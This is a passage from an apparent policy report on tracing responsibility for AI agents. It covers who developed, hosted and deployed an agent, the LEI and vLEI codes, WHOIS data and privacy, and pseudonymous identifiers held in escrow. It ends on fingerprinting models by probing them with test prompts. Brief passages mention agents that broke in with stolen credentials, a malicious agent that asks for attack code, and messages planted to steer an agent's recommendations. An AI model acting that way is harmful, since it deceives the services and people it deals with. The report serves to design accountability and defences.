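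A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from the public keys in common use today, which would let an attacker forge an agent's signature without stealing its key. Avizheh and colleagues cite a draft NIST recommendation to phase out the affected signature methods from 2030 and retire them by 2035. A register would have to let agents change methods without losing their history. Old signatures would also need independent proof of their date, such as a timestamp protected by a newer method, because anyone able to forge them could backdate the forgeries.

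Signatures can clear people as well as incriminate them. Avizheh and colleagues give the example of a malicious agent that asks an honest one to carry out a step in writing attack code. If the request is signed and the honest agent's owner has kept it, the owner can show who asked for the work.

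## How can the record show which companies stand behind an agent?

The hotel in Lisbon can use a valid signature to identify deployer B, but other companies may have contributed to the duplicate booking. Suppose one company trained model Y, another fine-tuned it on travel data, and a third built the booking software around it. B rents the software and runs it on a cloud provider's machines for customers such as Maria. If the register had a single field for the helper's "owner", any of these five companies could plausibly be listed there.

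### Who can stop the agent, correct it or pay

| Party | Part in the booking | Can it stop the helper? | Can it correct the fault? | Can it pay for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained model Y | Yes, if it also hosts the model; no, if the weights are open | By retraining the model | Often has the money, but may not be liable for a customer's use |
| Fine-tuner | Adapted the weights to travel | Only if it also hosts the altered model | By retraining or withdrawing its version | Often a small firm |
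| Integrator | Built the software, tools and standing instructions | Only if it kept remote access | By changing an instruction or removing a tool | Depends on its contract with B |
| Host | Runs the machines | By shutting down the machine or B's account | No | Its contract probably limits what it owes |
| Deployer | Runs the helper for customers | Yes | By changing settings, or by asking the integrator | Usually the first company that the hotel would sue |
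| Principal | Asked for the trip | By withdrawing permission | By changing her instructions | For what she authorised, up to what she owns |

One company can fill several of these roles, and two companies can share a single role. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) gives the example of a service that Anthropic announced in May 2026. Anthropic's servers run the model and determine the agent's next step, while the customer's machines, or those of a provider such as Cloudflare, carry out the actions. Such an agent has two hosts. Anthropic can stop it from choosing any further steps, and the customer can cut off its access to its tools.

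The host may also hold the agent's signing keys. GLEIF notes that a company running an agent on its own machines keeps control of the keys, while cloud hosting shifts control towards the host. Who controls the keys affects whom a court can order to disable one and whose systems a thief would attack.

Contracts complicate the question of who pays. According to legal commentary that GLEIF reviews, courts are likely to look first at an agent's terms of service, which tend to shift responsibility towards the user. The integrator could then owe the hotel nothing, even if it is the company best able to repair the fault. A register can at least record which company has each role and since when. The dates matter because B may change its host or its fine-tuned model while the helper keeps its name.

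Company names are unreliable in such fields. Italy's central credit register used to identify foreign borrowers by name and country alone. If one bank reported a loan to "ABC S.A." and another reported a loan to "ABC Société anonyme", the register would count one company as two and understate its total debt. Italian authorities reduced these errors by adding the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies one company or other legal entity worldwide.

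### How the LEI works

During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to quickly identify the parties to international deals. The G20 governments backed a common code for identifying them in 2011. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, set up the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in 2014 to run the system. GLEIF accredits the organisations that issue codes, including stock exchanges, business registers and data companies. In July 2026 there were 39 accredited organisations.

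A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code of 20 letters and digits. The first four identify the issuer that created the code, the next 14 identify the entity, and the last two are check digits that catch typing errors. Nothing in the code describes the company, so it stays the same when the company changes its name or address. A company can also move its code to another issuer. When the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing codes in 2026, another Croatian issuer took over the ones it managed. A registry of agents would need a similar arrangement in case one of its registrars closed.

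Each code leads to a free public record in two parts. The "who is who" part contains the entity's official name, registered and headquarters addresses, legal form and number in its national business register. The "who owns whom" part, which issuers began to collect in May 2017, lists two parents. The direct parent is the nearest company that includes the entity in its group accounts, and the ultimate parent is the highest company that does so. Because these definitions follow accounting rules, the record can miss other forms of control. British and American authorities told the FSB that information about control would be more useful to them, though harder to collect.

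The entity supplies its own data. The issuer checks that data against a business register or legal documents before publishing the record, and again at each annual renewal. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), public sources fully confirmed the "who is who" data for 87.9% of entities in June 2026. But issuers had fully confirmed only 51.2% of the reported links to direct parents that have a code, and 42.6% of those links relied on the entity's own statement.

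Anyone can challenge a record. In July 2026 issuers closed 6,813 challenges, taking ten days on average, and corrected the record in about two thirds of them, according to GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026).

When a company dissolves or merges into another, its record stays in the database. The company's status becomes inactive, the code's status becomes retired, and the record can name a successor. Duplicate codes have their own status. A *lapsed* code means only that the annual renewal is overdue, and the company may still be in business. An agent register could likewise list an agent's status separately from the status of its record. An investigator would handle an agent that B has shut down differently from one that B has not confirmed for two years.

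### Lapsed codes and missing parents

In July 2026, GLEIF's database had 3.13 million codes that it counts as active, but 1,187,480 of these (38%) had lapsed, meaning they had gone over a year without a check. GLEIF still scored the data at 100% for timeliness and 99.99% for validity, because these scores measure whether the records follow the system's own rules.

Renewal varies greatly by country. In the second quarter of 2026, owners renewed 57.1% of codes overall. The rate was 89.8% in Japan and 78.5% in India, but about 2% in China, which has about 100,000 codes.

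Nearly all entities (99%) have answered the question about parents, but few answers identify a parent. GLEIF reports that 4% name a direct parent with an LEI, 4% have a parent without an LEI, and 3% cannot make the information public. The other 89% report no direct parent under the accounting definition.

Many of the entities in that last figure have no parent company to report, which makes it less alarming. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) broke down the reasons for not naming an ultimate parent. Across the FSB's member countries, individuals controlled 19% of entities. Another 28% had a parent that does not consolidate them in its accounts, which can happen with investment funds and governments, and 22% had no known controller, for example because many shareholders each owned a small part.

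The comparison is more useful without these entities. If 4% name a parent with a code and 7% have a parent without one or keep the information private, an investigator can find the next company for only about a third of this group. Withheld information is a particular problem in the United States, where 22% of entities in the 2019 review cited a lack of consent or another obstacle to naming their ultimate parent. The American derivatives regulator wanted fewer grounds for opting out.

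Errors are much rarer than omissions. In *gleif_ownership*, Peixoto (2026) turned GLEIF's file of 1 October 2026 into a network of 170,510 links between entities and their parents. Only four entities appeared as their own parents, and a few ownership percentages were above 100. But just 12% of the links gave an ownership percentage at all.

### Which companies have a code?

Whether a company has a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) depends largely on what it does. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board found that LEIs identified the reporting parties for nearly 100% of derivatives trades by value in most of its member countries. But only 2% to 7% of all eligible entities had an LEI in Canada, the EU and the United States, and fewer than 0.1% had one in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and Turkey.

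Large companies are much more likely to have an LEI. Preliminary data from nine EU countries showed that 7% of bank borrowers had one, but they owed 48% of the money. In Spain, 77% of large firms had an LEI, compared with 56% of medium-sized ones. Even the biggest banking groups often had LEIs for the parent company but not for every subsidiary.

The number of codes has more than doubled since then, but adoption is still uneven. The FSB (2024) reported wide use in derivatives and securities markets but slow adoption in cross-border payments, which it attributed to cost and weak incentives.

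A bank's entry could almost certainly contain an LEI today, but a start-up that fine-tunes models might well have none. If a register made the LEI compulsory for every role in the table of parties, a two-person integrator would have to buy a code and renew it every year. In 2019 most companies could get one for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less. That is a small cost for a business, but perhaps enough to deter somebody who gives software away. Maria could not use an LEI to identify herself as principal, because the code is for legal entities and, in some cases, sole traders.

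### "No LEI, no trade"

The largest test of a compulsory code came with MiFID II, a set of EU rules for financial markets that took effect on 3 January 2018. Investment firms had to include in their trade reports the LEI of any client that was a legal entity. If such a client had no LEI, the firm could not trade for it. Ferraris (2018) called this rule "no-LEI no-trade" in *LEI and MiFID II*, a presentation for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

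The rule had an effect before it started. Issuers created more than half a million codes during 2017, according to WatersTechnology's *LEI Grace Period Ends July 2*, while the worldwide total in 2019 was about 1.4 million. *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explained that the rule applied wherever the client was based, so it also reached companies that European regulators do not supervise.

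Many clients were still not ready in January. For six months, ESMA therefore let firms trade for a client without a code if they first collected the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. Exchanges had a harder problem because they had to report an LEI for every company whose shares or bonds they traded. A broker could list a foreign company's shares on a German exchange without asking that company, so the exchange needed a code from a company with which it had no contract. During the transition, exchanges could report their own code instead. ESMA ended the transition on schedule in July 2018, after coverage had risen sharply.

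An agent register could face the same difficulty with parties further up the supply chain. B can demand a code from the integrator it pays, but it has no such leverage over someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model and published it for free.

The rule was better at getting companies to buy codes than to keep them current. Firms that report trades must renew their LEIs, but Ferraris confirms that their clients only have to obtain one. According to the FSB's review, about 350,000 parties to derivatives contracts in the EU had a duty to renew, and fewer than 1% of the codes in their reports had lapsed. By comparison, owners renewed only 61.3% of all codes in the EU and Britain in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the gap is probably due to the kind of company involved, since a firm that trades derivatives uses its code constantly.

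Most LEI owners gain little from paying to renew unless they are required to. Financial institutions told the FSB that regulators and large banks benefit most from LEIs, while the companies being identified, many of them small, pay the fees. A company that needed an LEI for one bond purchase has no obvious reason to pay again the following year.

Rules do not fully explain renewal rates. In January 2019, Japan's renewal rate was 92%, although none of its rules required a company to get an LEI. The rate in the United States was 46%, although it required renewal for some purposes. Japan had only about 8,000 codes at the time, and companies that get a code voluntarily may have a lasting use for it.

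A lapsed code causes problems besides an outdated address. If a company changes its name and nobody updates the record, an issuer may give it a second code. After a merger, it may be unclear which code survives. Outsiders can still challenge the record, but the issuer generally cannot correct it without the company's agreement. These problems would be worse for agents, which change more often than companies do. If platforms checked that an agent's entry was current every time the agent made a purchase, its deployer would have a reason to renew the entry for as long as the agent was in use. If they checked only at registration, entries would probably lapse, as companies' codes did under MiFID II.

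### The verifiable LEI

Because LEIs are public, anyone can put B's code on a booking. The *verifiable LEI*, or vLEI, is a signed digital credential that lets a company prove that a code is its own and show who may act for it. The vLEI now has an international standard, ISO 17442-3, according to GLEIF's *The missing trust layer in digital assets* (2026).

The system works as a chain of signed permissions, like the ones that connect Maria's agent to its helpers. A GLEIF-approved issuer gives the company a credential. Another credential names an officer and their role, such as chief financial officer. *Agentic AI in Payments* proposes one more link, the *Agent Mandate Credential*, which the officer would give to an agent. It would state what the agent may do, with whom, up to what amount and until when.

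In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer lets a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a fixed limit. When the agent finds a good moment to trade, it sends the order and all its credentials to a payment company. The payment company checks the chain of credentials, then moves the money using account details that the agent never sees.

GLEIF argues that a precise and permanent identity for agents may take a long time to develop, and that for now it may be enough to control who directs agents and what they may do. This amounts to thin identity, but unlike the A-corp, it would work for existing companies.

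GLEIF has not decided whether the proposal would let an agent pass its mandate to sub-agents or require each sub-agent to get its own credential from a human officer. Under the second option, sub-agents started overnight would have to wait until an officer was available. Payment companies also lack a standard way to receive and check these credentials. And the mandate would not prove that the running agent has the same configuration as the one the officer approved.

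Tests with AI agents are at an early stage. GLEIF's September 2026 paper describes two pilots, one for paying suppliers and one for buying data for background checks, but presents both as concepts. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that the Bank for International Settlements has tested the vLEI in Project Aperta, a prototype for sharing financial data across borders. Agents came up there only as a possible later use. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, Alexandre Kech, argues that the law already assigns responsibility for agents but that there is no fast way to prove which organisation is behind one. The argument is reasonable, but GLEIF has a financial interest in the answer because it receives part of the fee for every code.

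### From one agent to its parent company

Suppose deployer B is B Travel, an Irish company. It belongs to B Holding in the Netherlands, which belongs to B Group, a listed American company. All three have current LEIs, and an officer of B Travel has given the booking helper a mandate credential.

The hotel checks the credential and finds the officer's role and B Travel's LEI. The "who is who" record gives B Travel's registered address and its number in the Irish business register, so the hotel knows where to send its complaint. The "who owns whom" record lists B Holding as the direct parent and B Group as the ultimate parent. A regulator could then search for other subsidiaries of B Group and check whether their agents also make duplicate bookings.

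Recording the parent company is useful for connecting incidents and for finding somebody senior enough to order a subsidiary to stop its agents. It is less useful for recovering money, because B Group is a separate legal person and ordinarily does not owe B Travel's debts.

Small changes to the ownership would break this chain:

| Change | What B Travel's record shows | Where the hotel ends up |
|---|---|---|
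| The founder owns B Travel personally | A natural person controls it, with no name | At B Travel |
| Two groups own half each and neither consolidates it | No parent under the accounting definition | At B Travel |
| B Holding and B Group have no LEI | The parent has no LEI | At B Travel |
| The parent refuses consent | The information is not public | At B Travel |
| B Holding sells B Travel after the code has lapsed | B Holding and B Group, as before | At the wrong group |

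The sale is the most misleading case because its record is complete but outdated, while the other records are visibly missing information. The hotel could notice the problem only by checking the code's status and the date of the last renewal.

A shell company can pass every check. Suppose the founder sets up another company, C, with no staff and almost no money, and makes it the deployer of the helpers. C buys an LEI. The issuer compares C's name and address with the business register, finds that they match, and marks the data as fully confirmed. C truthfully reports that a natural person controls it, but the record does not include that person's name. The officer's credential and the helper's mandate are both valid. The hotel then wins its case against C but cannot collect any money.

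GLEIF could reduce this gap by adding the names of the people who ultimately control each entity. In 2019, the FSB suggested that it consider doing so. An agent register that lists the other parties would also give the hotel someone else to contact, such as C's host. The host can shut the helpers down whether or not C answers, and its billing records may show who has been paying for the machines.

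## How accurate and how public can the responsible party's details be?

Few people object when a register publishes a company's name and address, as the LEI system does. A register of agents would also list private people such as Maria, who may not want shops, advertisers and thieves to know which agent is hers. The best evidence on how to treat such details comes from internet domain names. For decades anyone could look up who had registered a name, but since 2018 the companies that sell names have hidden most of these details.

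### The record behind a domain name

Suppose Maria buys a .com address for her blog from a *registrar*, a company that sells domain names. The registrar reports the sale to the *registry*, which keeps the master list of all names ending in .com. Maria is the *registrant*, the party entitled to use the name. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, sets the rules for registries and registrars through contracts. Its rules on registration data cover generic endings such as .com and .org, but not national ones such as .de.

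*WHOIS* is the older service for looking up a domain name. It returns plain text listing the registrar, the registration's start and expiry dates, the servers that direct traffic for the name, and the registrant's name and contact details. Older records also list separate administrative and technical contacts. Its successor, *RDAP* (the Registration Data Access Protocol), returns the same kind of information in a fixed format that software can read, and can vary its answer depending on who is asking.

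The registry and the registrar may each hold a copy of a record, and the copies sometimes disagree. *WHOIS Right?* (2024) compared 164 million records for 55 million domain names. For 7.6% of the names, the records disagreed on the registrar's official number, the dates or the servers. Where WHOIS and RDAP differed, RDAP was right 78% of the time. Hardly anyone has a motive to falsify these facts, so most mismatches probably come from keeping the same data in several places. An agent registry with many registrars would need a rule for which copy is authoritative.

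### A working contact and a true name

ICANN commissioned NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) to find out how many records were accurate. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, sampled 1,419 of the 101 million domain names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. It checked whether the registrant's address could receive mail and whether an independent source, such as a phone book, linked the registrant to that address. It then phoned the registrants, using numbers it had found elsewhere, and asked them to confirm the registration and every detail in the record.

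Only 23% of WHOIS records passed every check, but this understates their accuracy because a registrant who never answered the phone counted as a failure. Roughly a quarter of all records had a good address and a registrant whom NORC could trace but not interview. Another 21% had serious faults, such as a registrant whom NORC could not locate at all, and 8% failed every check, with an undeliverable address and no registrant found. The share of deliberately false records was therefore probably below 29%, but the study doesn't show how far below.

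None of the registrants NORC reached denied registering their domain name, which suggests that few people were using stolen identities. NORC's explanation is that nobody asked for proof, so a registrant could invent a name. One obviously false address read "1 Mucky Road, Mucksville". Other errors were careless, such as entering "self" as the name. Some people gave partial details because they did not want their home address on the internet, but NORC could still find several of them.

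ICANN later built an automated system to test records twice a year. *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Phase 2 Cycle 6 Report* (ICANN, 2018) gives the last results, which cover 12,000 records. The system tested whether details had the right format and whether they worked, for example whether an email bounced or a phone rang. The table orders the results of both studies by how demanding each check is.

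| Check | Records that passed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one working email address or phone number | 98% | ICANN, 2018 |
| Correct format for every contact detail | 82% | ICANN, 2018 |
| Every email address, phone number and postal address works | 56% | ICANN, 2018 |
| Deliverable address, and a traceable registrant who acknowledges the name | 46% | NORC, 2010 |
| The same, plus an independent link between name and address, and every detail confirmed | 23% | NORC, 2010 |

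The 98% and the 23% are compatible because they measure different things. A record can list a working mailbox for an invented person. ICANN planned a further phase to test identity but never carried it out, and it stopped the whole programme after the EU's data protection law took effect, according to ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Project Information* (2023).

An agent registry should record separately whether and when someone checked the responsible party's name and contact details, because the contact details can work even if the name is false.

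Correcting bad entries also proved hard. ICANN opened 4,681 cases from its January 2017 test of records. It closed 2,669 of them before sending the registrar a notice, half of them because the record had already changed. Of the 2,012 cases that led to a notice, about 70% ended with the registrar suspending the domain name and only 16% with a new or updated record. Suspension stops the use of a name but does not help an investigator identify the person behind it. ICANN also took four to five months to start work on each batch of results, by which time most AI agents would have finished their jobs.

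### What an email check catches

Domain registrars must now verify that a registrant can receive messages. As OpenSRS's *Does Whois verification timing affect DNS Abuse rates?* explains, the registrant has 15 days to respond to a message sent to the email address or phone number in the record. If the registrant doesn't respond, the registrar suspends the domain name. Once a registrant has verified their contact details, the same registrar can accept those details for other domain names without checking them again.

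Criminals easily pass email verification. Namecheap's *The ICANN86 verification debate* (2026) examined 5.35 million domain names at the registrar Spaceship over one year. Of the 84,416 names that Spaceship suspended for abuse such as phishing, 98% had passed email verification, and the median suspension came 69 days after registration. OpenSRS, a wholesale service of the registrar Tucows, found that 82% of a sample of abusive names used contact details already verified for an earlier name.

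Both companies use these figures to argue against stricter deadlines, which would cost them money and customers. However, Namecheap's own numbers also support the check. Spaceship suspended 10,219 names for failing verification, and 1,572 of them (15%) were also abusive, about ten times the 1.6% rate among all names. Failing the check is therefore a useful warning sign, although passing it is only weak evidence that a name is legitimate. The other 8,647 suspensions affected people with no known connection to abuse.

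Identity checks may do more. ICANN (2025) summarises a study of which registrar and registry features are associated with phishing, based on over 29,000 domain names, half of them malicious. Abuse was more common with low prices, automated registration and a lack of identity verification, and less common with checks on business customers and limits on registration by software. These are correlations, and a phisher who meets an identity check may move to a laxer registrar. A register of agents could have the same weakness, since it would have to let software create entries in bulk and could not rely on every registrar being strict.

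### Names behind a proxy

A registrant can also keep details out of the public record without lying. ICANN's *Terms of Reference for WHOIS Registrant Identification Studies* (2009) describes two kinds of service that allow this. A *privacy service* replaces some of the registrant's contact details with its own and forwards mail. A *proxy service* registers the domain name itself and licenses it to the customer, so the public record shows only the proxy.

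In 2010 about 15% of domain names were registered to one of these services, and NORC found that their records were the most accurate, since the services had no reason to misstate their own names and addresses. A record can therefore be true without identifying the person an investigator wants. Similarly, if deployer A registered Maria's agent in its own name, the entry would be accurate but wouldn't identify Maria.

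Criminals use privacy and proxy services modestly more than other people do. According to CIO's *Exposing hidden domain registrations could hurt innocent users more than criminals*, which reports on Clayton and Mansfield's *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*, between 29% and 55% of criminals' domain names were behind such a service, depending on the type of crime. So were 28% of banks' names and 44% of adult websites' names. Refusing every name behind a proxy would therefore exclude more than a quarter of banks' names and still admit many criminals' names. The study also found that around 90% of people who register names for malicious purposes give no valid phone number.

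A strict rule on phone numbers would not cleanly separate legitimate registrations from the rest either, because between a quarter and two thirds of the legitimate ones, depending on the type, also lacked valid contact details.

### Redaction after 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018 and restricted the publication of personal details in WHOIS. ICANN responded with a temporary policy that let registries and registrars redact contact data from public records. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) describes how the data then became unavailable to the public. By Interisle's count, as cited in M3AAWG and APWG's *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (2021), redaction covered 57% of generic domain names. Redaction and privacy and proxy services together hid the registrants of 86.5%.

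Much of this redaction went beyond what the law required. The GDPR protects people, not companies, but ICANN's policy let registrars redact the details of both. In a sample of 1,600 domain names from before the change, NORC's *WHOIS Registrant Identification Study* attributed 39% to companies and other legal persons and 33% to individuals. Chapin (2021), writing to ICANN's chair for Interisle, said the policy had let registrars withhold over five times as much contact information as the GDPR required. Interisle's sponsors included a business group within ICANN that wants more access, and the estimate depends on how the law is read. But the basic complaint is sound. Hiding everything is cheaper for a registrar than sorting people from companies, and carries no risk of a privacy fine.

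Redaction's effect on investigators is harder to measure. M3AAWG and APWG, two associations that fight spam and phishing, surveyed WHOIS users and called for a working system to give accredited investigators access. Interisle also reports that redaction impedes investigations. Both describe a real loss of information, but neither establishes how many crimes went unsolved because of it. The public could no longer see registrants' email addresses, and CircleID's *At the Crossroads* (2020) found that some registrars' replacement contact channels failed to deliver messages.

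Redaction has also made a hidden owner useless as a warning sign. DNS Research Federation's *Privacy/Proxy Services* found that registration data was not directly available for 88% of the abusive domain names it studied, which is close to Interisle's figure of 86.5% for domain names in general.

Open records can also be misused. For *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse*, researchers registered domain names under artificial identities and recorded for six months how outsiders misused the published details. The amount of misuse varied with the top-level domain, the type of domain name and whether the lookup service had protection against automated harvesting. The experiment predates redaction, so it cannot show how much spam redaction prevented. The results do suggest that a registry could limit bulk copying while still answering single queries, which would be a milder remedy than redaction.

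Some registration data no longer exists, even in unpublished records. GoDaddy told customers that from August 2025 it would delete administrative, billing and technical contacts unless a registry required them, according to a notice reproduced in *GoDaddy deleting most ancillary registration contact information*. This is good privacy practice, but an agent register would need to keep the technical contact, who is more likely than the registered owner to be able to stop an agent.

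### Asking for a hidden name

In November 2023 ICANN opened a central service through which police, trademark owners and others can ask registrars for redacted data. ICANN (2026) reports that people looked up more than 40,400 domain names in two years and submitted about 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% of the requests and denied 55%. In the remaining 19%, the registrar released only part of the data or the data was already public.

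The denial rate overstates how often registrars refused a proper request. The *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), by GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic names, found that up to June 2025 registrars cited applicable law as a reason for denial 651 times and incomplete requests 639 times. OpenSRS adds that domain owners looking for help sometimes used the service by mistake, and that registrars had to record these requests as denied. Domain Incite reported that OpenSRS's parent company, Tucows, left the service partly for this reason.

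But the same figures leave out many people who never made a request. Of 32,690 lookups up to June 2025, 13,528 were for domain names whose endings the service did not cover, and 7,812 led to registrars that had chosen not to take part. At the end of the two years, participating registrars managed only 46% of domain names with generic endings. Approved requests took nearly eight days on average, which would be acceptable for a lawsuit but too slow for stopping an agent.

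Requests could also fail because registrars have no duty to reveal the customer behind a proxy service, even one they run themselves. A request could come back marked "publicly available" when the only public name was the proxy's, and the requester then had to start again outside the system.

Registrars also have to check whether someone who claims to be a police officer is one. The GNSO committee recommended a way to authenticate requesters, beginning with law enforcement. According to OpenSRS's *ICANN86 Policy Recap*, ICANN's board declined to build a larger disclosure system because the expected use did not justify the cost, and a new team is now revising the plan. The team's tasks include deadlines for urgent requests and access to the data behind proxies.

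The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, sets firmer duties. Article 28 requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete registration data and to publish their procedures for verifying it. They must publish non-personal data, such as a company's name, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. But under the directive's preamble, they should in particular verify at least one means of contact. Unless national law requires more, a registrar could probably meet that standard with the kind of email check that nearly all the abusive names at Spaceship had passed.

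### Identifiers that keep the principal private

WHOIS began by publishing registrants' details in full and added privacy later. Hadfield and colleagues would build privacy into an agent register from the start. Maria's agent would register with a third party, which would link the agent to her and issue a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier* (PPID). A shop that sees the PPID learns that somebody is responsible for the agent, but not who. The registry can trace the PPID back to her if needed.

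The word "pairwise" comes from login systems, where a provider gives each website a different identifier for the same user. A registry could do this for agents by computing a hash:

PPID = H(secret, agent's record number, shop's name)

H stands for the hash function. The same inputs always give the same string, so the shoe shop recognises Maria's agent when it returns and can ban it if it misbehaves. The hotel in Lisbon sees a different string, and the two businesses cannot match the strings without the registry's secret.

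Hadfield and colleagues also compare a PPID to a licence plate, which looks the same to everybody. A register would have to choose between a fixed identifier like a plate and pairwise identifiers that differ from shop to shop. With a fixed identifier, shops can warn one another about a dangerous agent, but they can also assemble a record of everything Maria buys. With pairwise identifiers, each shop would report incidents to the registry, and only the registry could see that they concern one agent. There is a precedent in domain-name policy. GNSO's draft *DNSAM PDP Initial Report* (2026) would require a registrar that finds one abusive name to check the same customer's other names, which it can do without publishing who the customer is.

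If the agent signs every request with the same key, shops could link its different identifiers by matching the public key. The agent needs a separate key for each counterparty, or at least for each group of counterparties that is allowed to know it as the same agent.

When a shop needs a particular fact about Maria or her agent, *selective disclosure* lets the agent reveal one attribute from a signed record and hide the others. In a common method, the registry adds a random number to each attribute, hashes each pair, and signs the list of hashes. To prove its spending limit, the agent sends the shop the signed list, the limit, and the limit's random number. The shop recomputes that hash and finds it on the list, so it knows the registry vouched for the limit. It can't work out the other attributes by hashing likely values, such as common surnames, because it doesn't have their random numbers.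 Shops could still recognize the agent by the list's unique signature, so the agent should use a newly signed copy of the record at each shop.

Chan and colleagues warn that none of this controls what recipients do with a name once they have it. A shop that has legitimately learned Maria's name can pass it on. The safest course is to reveal a name only to parties that need it to do their job.

The most sensitive facts would go into the *escrow* that Hadfield and colleagues propose, which opens only through a legal process. It could hold Maria's identity and perhaps the link between her and the PPID. A register could combine these tools as follows.

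| Enquirer | What it gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shop that sells to the agent | Proof of a valid registration, and the spending limit | Maria's name and her other purchases |
| Service that the agent is disrupting | A tested channel to someone who can stop the agent | Maria's name |
| Regulator that compares incidents | Whether several complaints concern one agent, user or model | Names, unless a law allows more |
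| Court | The name and address behind one identifier | Maria's unrelated agents and purchases |

### A shop and a court look up the same agent

Maria's agent orders a pair of running shoes for €90. It sends the shop the order, its PPID, a signed statement from the registry that the PPID is valid until Friday, and the spending limit of €100. The shop checks the registry's signature, the date and the limit. It also checks that the order was signed with the key named in the statement.

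The shop still has to check whether the registry has withdrawn the registration since it signed the statement. To avoid telling the registry where Maria shops, the shop can download a list of all withdrawn registrations every hour and search it locally, though an agent banned at noon might then get through until one o'clock. The shop accepts the order and stores it with the PPID and the signatures. For a pair of socks, the shop might skip the whole procedure, which Hadfield and colleagues' scheme would allow.

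A month later, an agent with the same PPID orders 300 pairs for delivery to a warehouse. The shop sends them, the bank reverses the card payments, and the shop has lost €27,000. It goes to court without knowing whom to sue:

1. The shop gives the court the PPID, the orders, the signatures and the bank's notice.
2. The court decides whether the evidence justifies opening the record. Hadfield and colleagues would allow this if the agent's actions caused harm, but who caused the harm is often what the parties dispute. The court would have to accept something weaker than proof, such as credible evidence of a loss connected to the identifier.
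3. The court orders disclosure of the name and address behind this one PPID. An order for "all records concerning the agent" would reveal purchases that have nothing to do with the case.
4. The registry finds the agent's record and the escrow holder releases the principal's details. Both must have kept the data, so the register needs a retention period at least as long as the time limit for bringing such a claim.
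5. The court notifies Maria before it rules on the claim. A thief may have copied her agent's key, and she needs a chance to say so.

The fourth step depends on the accuracy of the original entry. If the registry only checked an email address, the court may open the escrow and find an invented name. Checking identity documents at registration would make this less likely, although a criminal could still pay somebody else to register.

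Neither procedure would help while the 300 orders were still arriving. At that point, the shop needs the registry to forward an alert to the deployer without revealing any names or waiting for a judge. Some domain registrars' contact forms failed to deliver messages, so the registry should send regular test alerts and flag any entry whose contact does not answer.

### Objections and what remains of them

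Surveillance is the most serious worry, because anyone who can trace every PPID could in principle follow what people do through their agents, including what they ask about their health or politics. Chan and colleagues note that a government could force a deployer to reveal the users of particular systems. The usual safeguard is escrow, which is stronger if one institution holds the link between PPIDs and record numbers and another holds the names, so that neither can identify Maria alone. This protects people only where courts are independent. A government that controls both institutions can combine their records, and with the registry's secret it could compute Maria's PPID for every shop in the country and then demand the shops' records. The registry can limit the damage by never collecting a history of transactions, although the shops will still have their own records.

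A register of names would also attract thieves. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer's database, which links identifiers to user accounts, is already a target. A central register would be a larger one. Encryption and divided custody make theft harder. The register could also leave Maria's name with deployer A and record only that A has it. Fewer names would then sit in one place, but A would be acting as a proxy service, and no one could trace Maria through the register if A closed or lied. In the domain name system, according to OpenSRS, some ICANN participants worry about resellers who list themselves as a domain's owner without placing the customer's details in escrow. The customer may then have no way to prove that the name is theirs. Escrow can therefore protect the person whose details are held as well as those who have a claim against them.

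Pairwise identifiers address much of the concern about tracking across services, but they don't hide everything an agent reveals. The shoe shop needs a delivery address, and two shops can match customers by address alone. Chan and colleagues add that the times and details of an agent's activities, which an incident report might include, can be enough to identify its user. Pseudonyms will protect Maria best when her agent is reading, comparing or asking questions, and least when it has something sent to her home. Companies might also use an agent's history to influence it, for example by planting messages that lead it to recommend their products.

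The registry may add more fields over time, because services will press it to record any fact about users that correlates with fraud. Chan and colleagues warn that this could lead to a ranking of users in which people lose access to services because of a misleading correlation. A fixed list of fields, with a public procedure for adding one, would slow these additions, but services could still build their own rankings with the data they already hold.

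Someone who runs an agent at home has no deployer to obtain an identifier, and might have to hire one or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which can issue free security certificates to websites because it checks only that the applicant controls the web domain. Identity checks require documents and staff, and NORC predicted that registrants would pay for greater accuracy through their fees. A sensible registry would ask for a verified identity only where an agent can do serious harm, such as by moving large sums of money, and accept a working contact elsewhere.

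That leaves open who decides what counts as serious. A large shop loses little by demanding full verification for every purchase, and if enough shops do so, an optional check becomes compulsory in practice. People without the right papers would then be unable to use agents for ordinary errands. Hadfield and colleagues also expect that some people who do not use agents will have to prove to a website that they are not agents themselves.

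## Can an agent that shows no identifier be recognised by its behaviour?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and anyone who runs agents for crime has good reason to do the same. To recognise an agent that shows no identifier of its own, investigators need a *behavioural fingerprint*, a pattern in its answers, writing or traffic. A registry could store these fingerprints so that investigators could compare unknown agents with them.

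Some fingerprints identify a family of models from one developer, and some identify a single version. Others identify the *framework*, the software that turns a model's output into clicks or commands. But investigators usually want to identify the individual agent that placed an order or sent a message.

### Answers to test questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, showed that eight questions are often enough to identify a model. Some of their questions are direct, such as "Who created you?" Others are harmful requests, questions on controversial subjects or prompts that mix several languages. The direct questions often get false answers (SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3), but a false answer still helps if other models answer differently.

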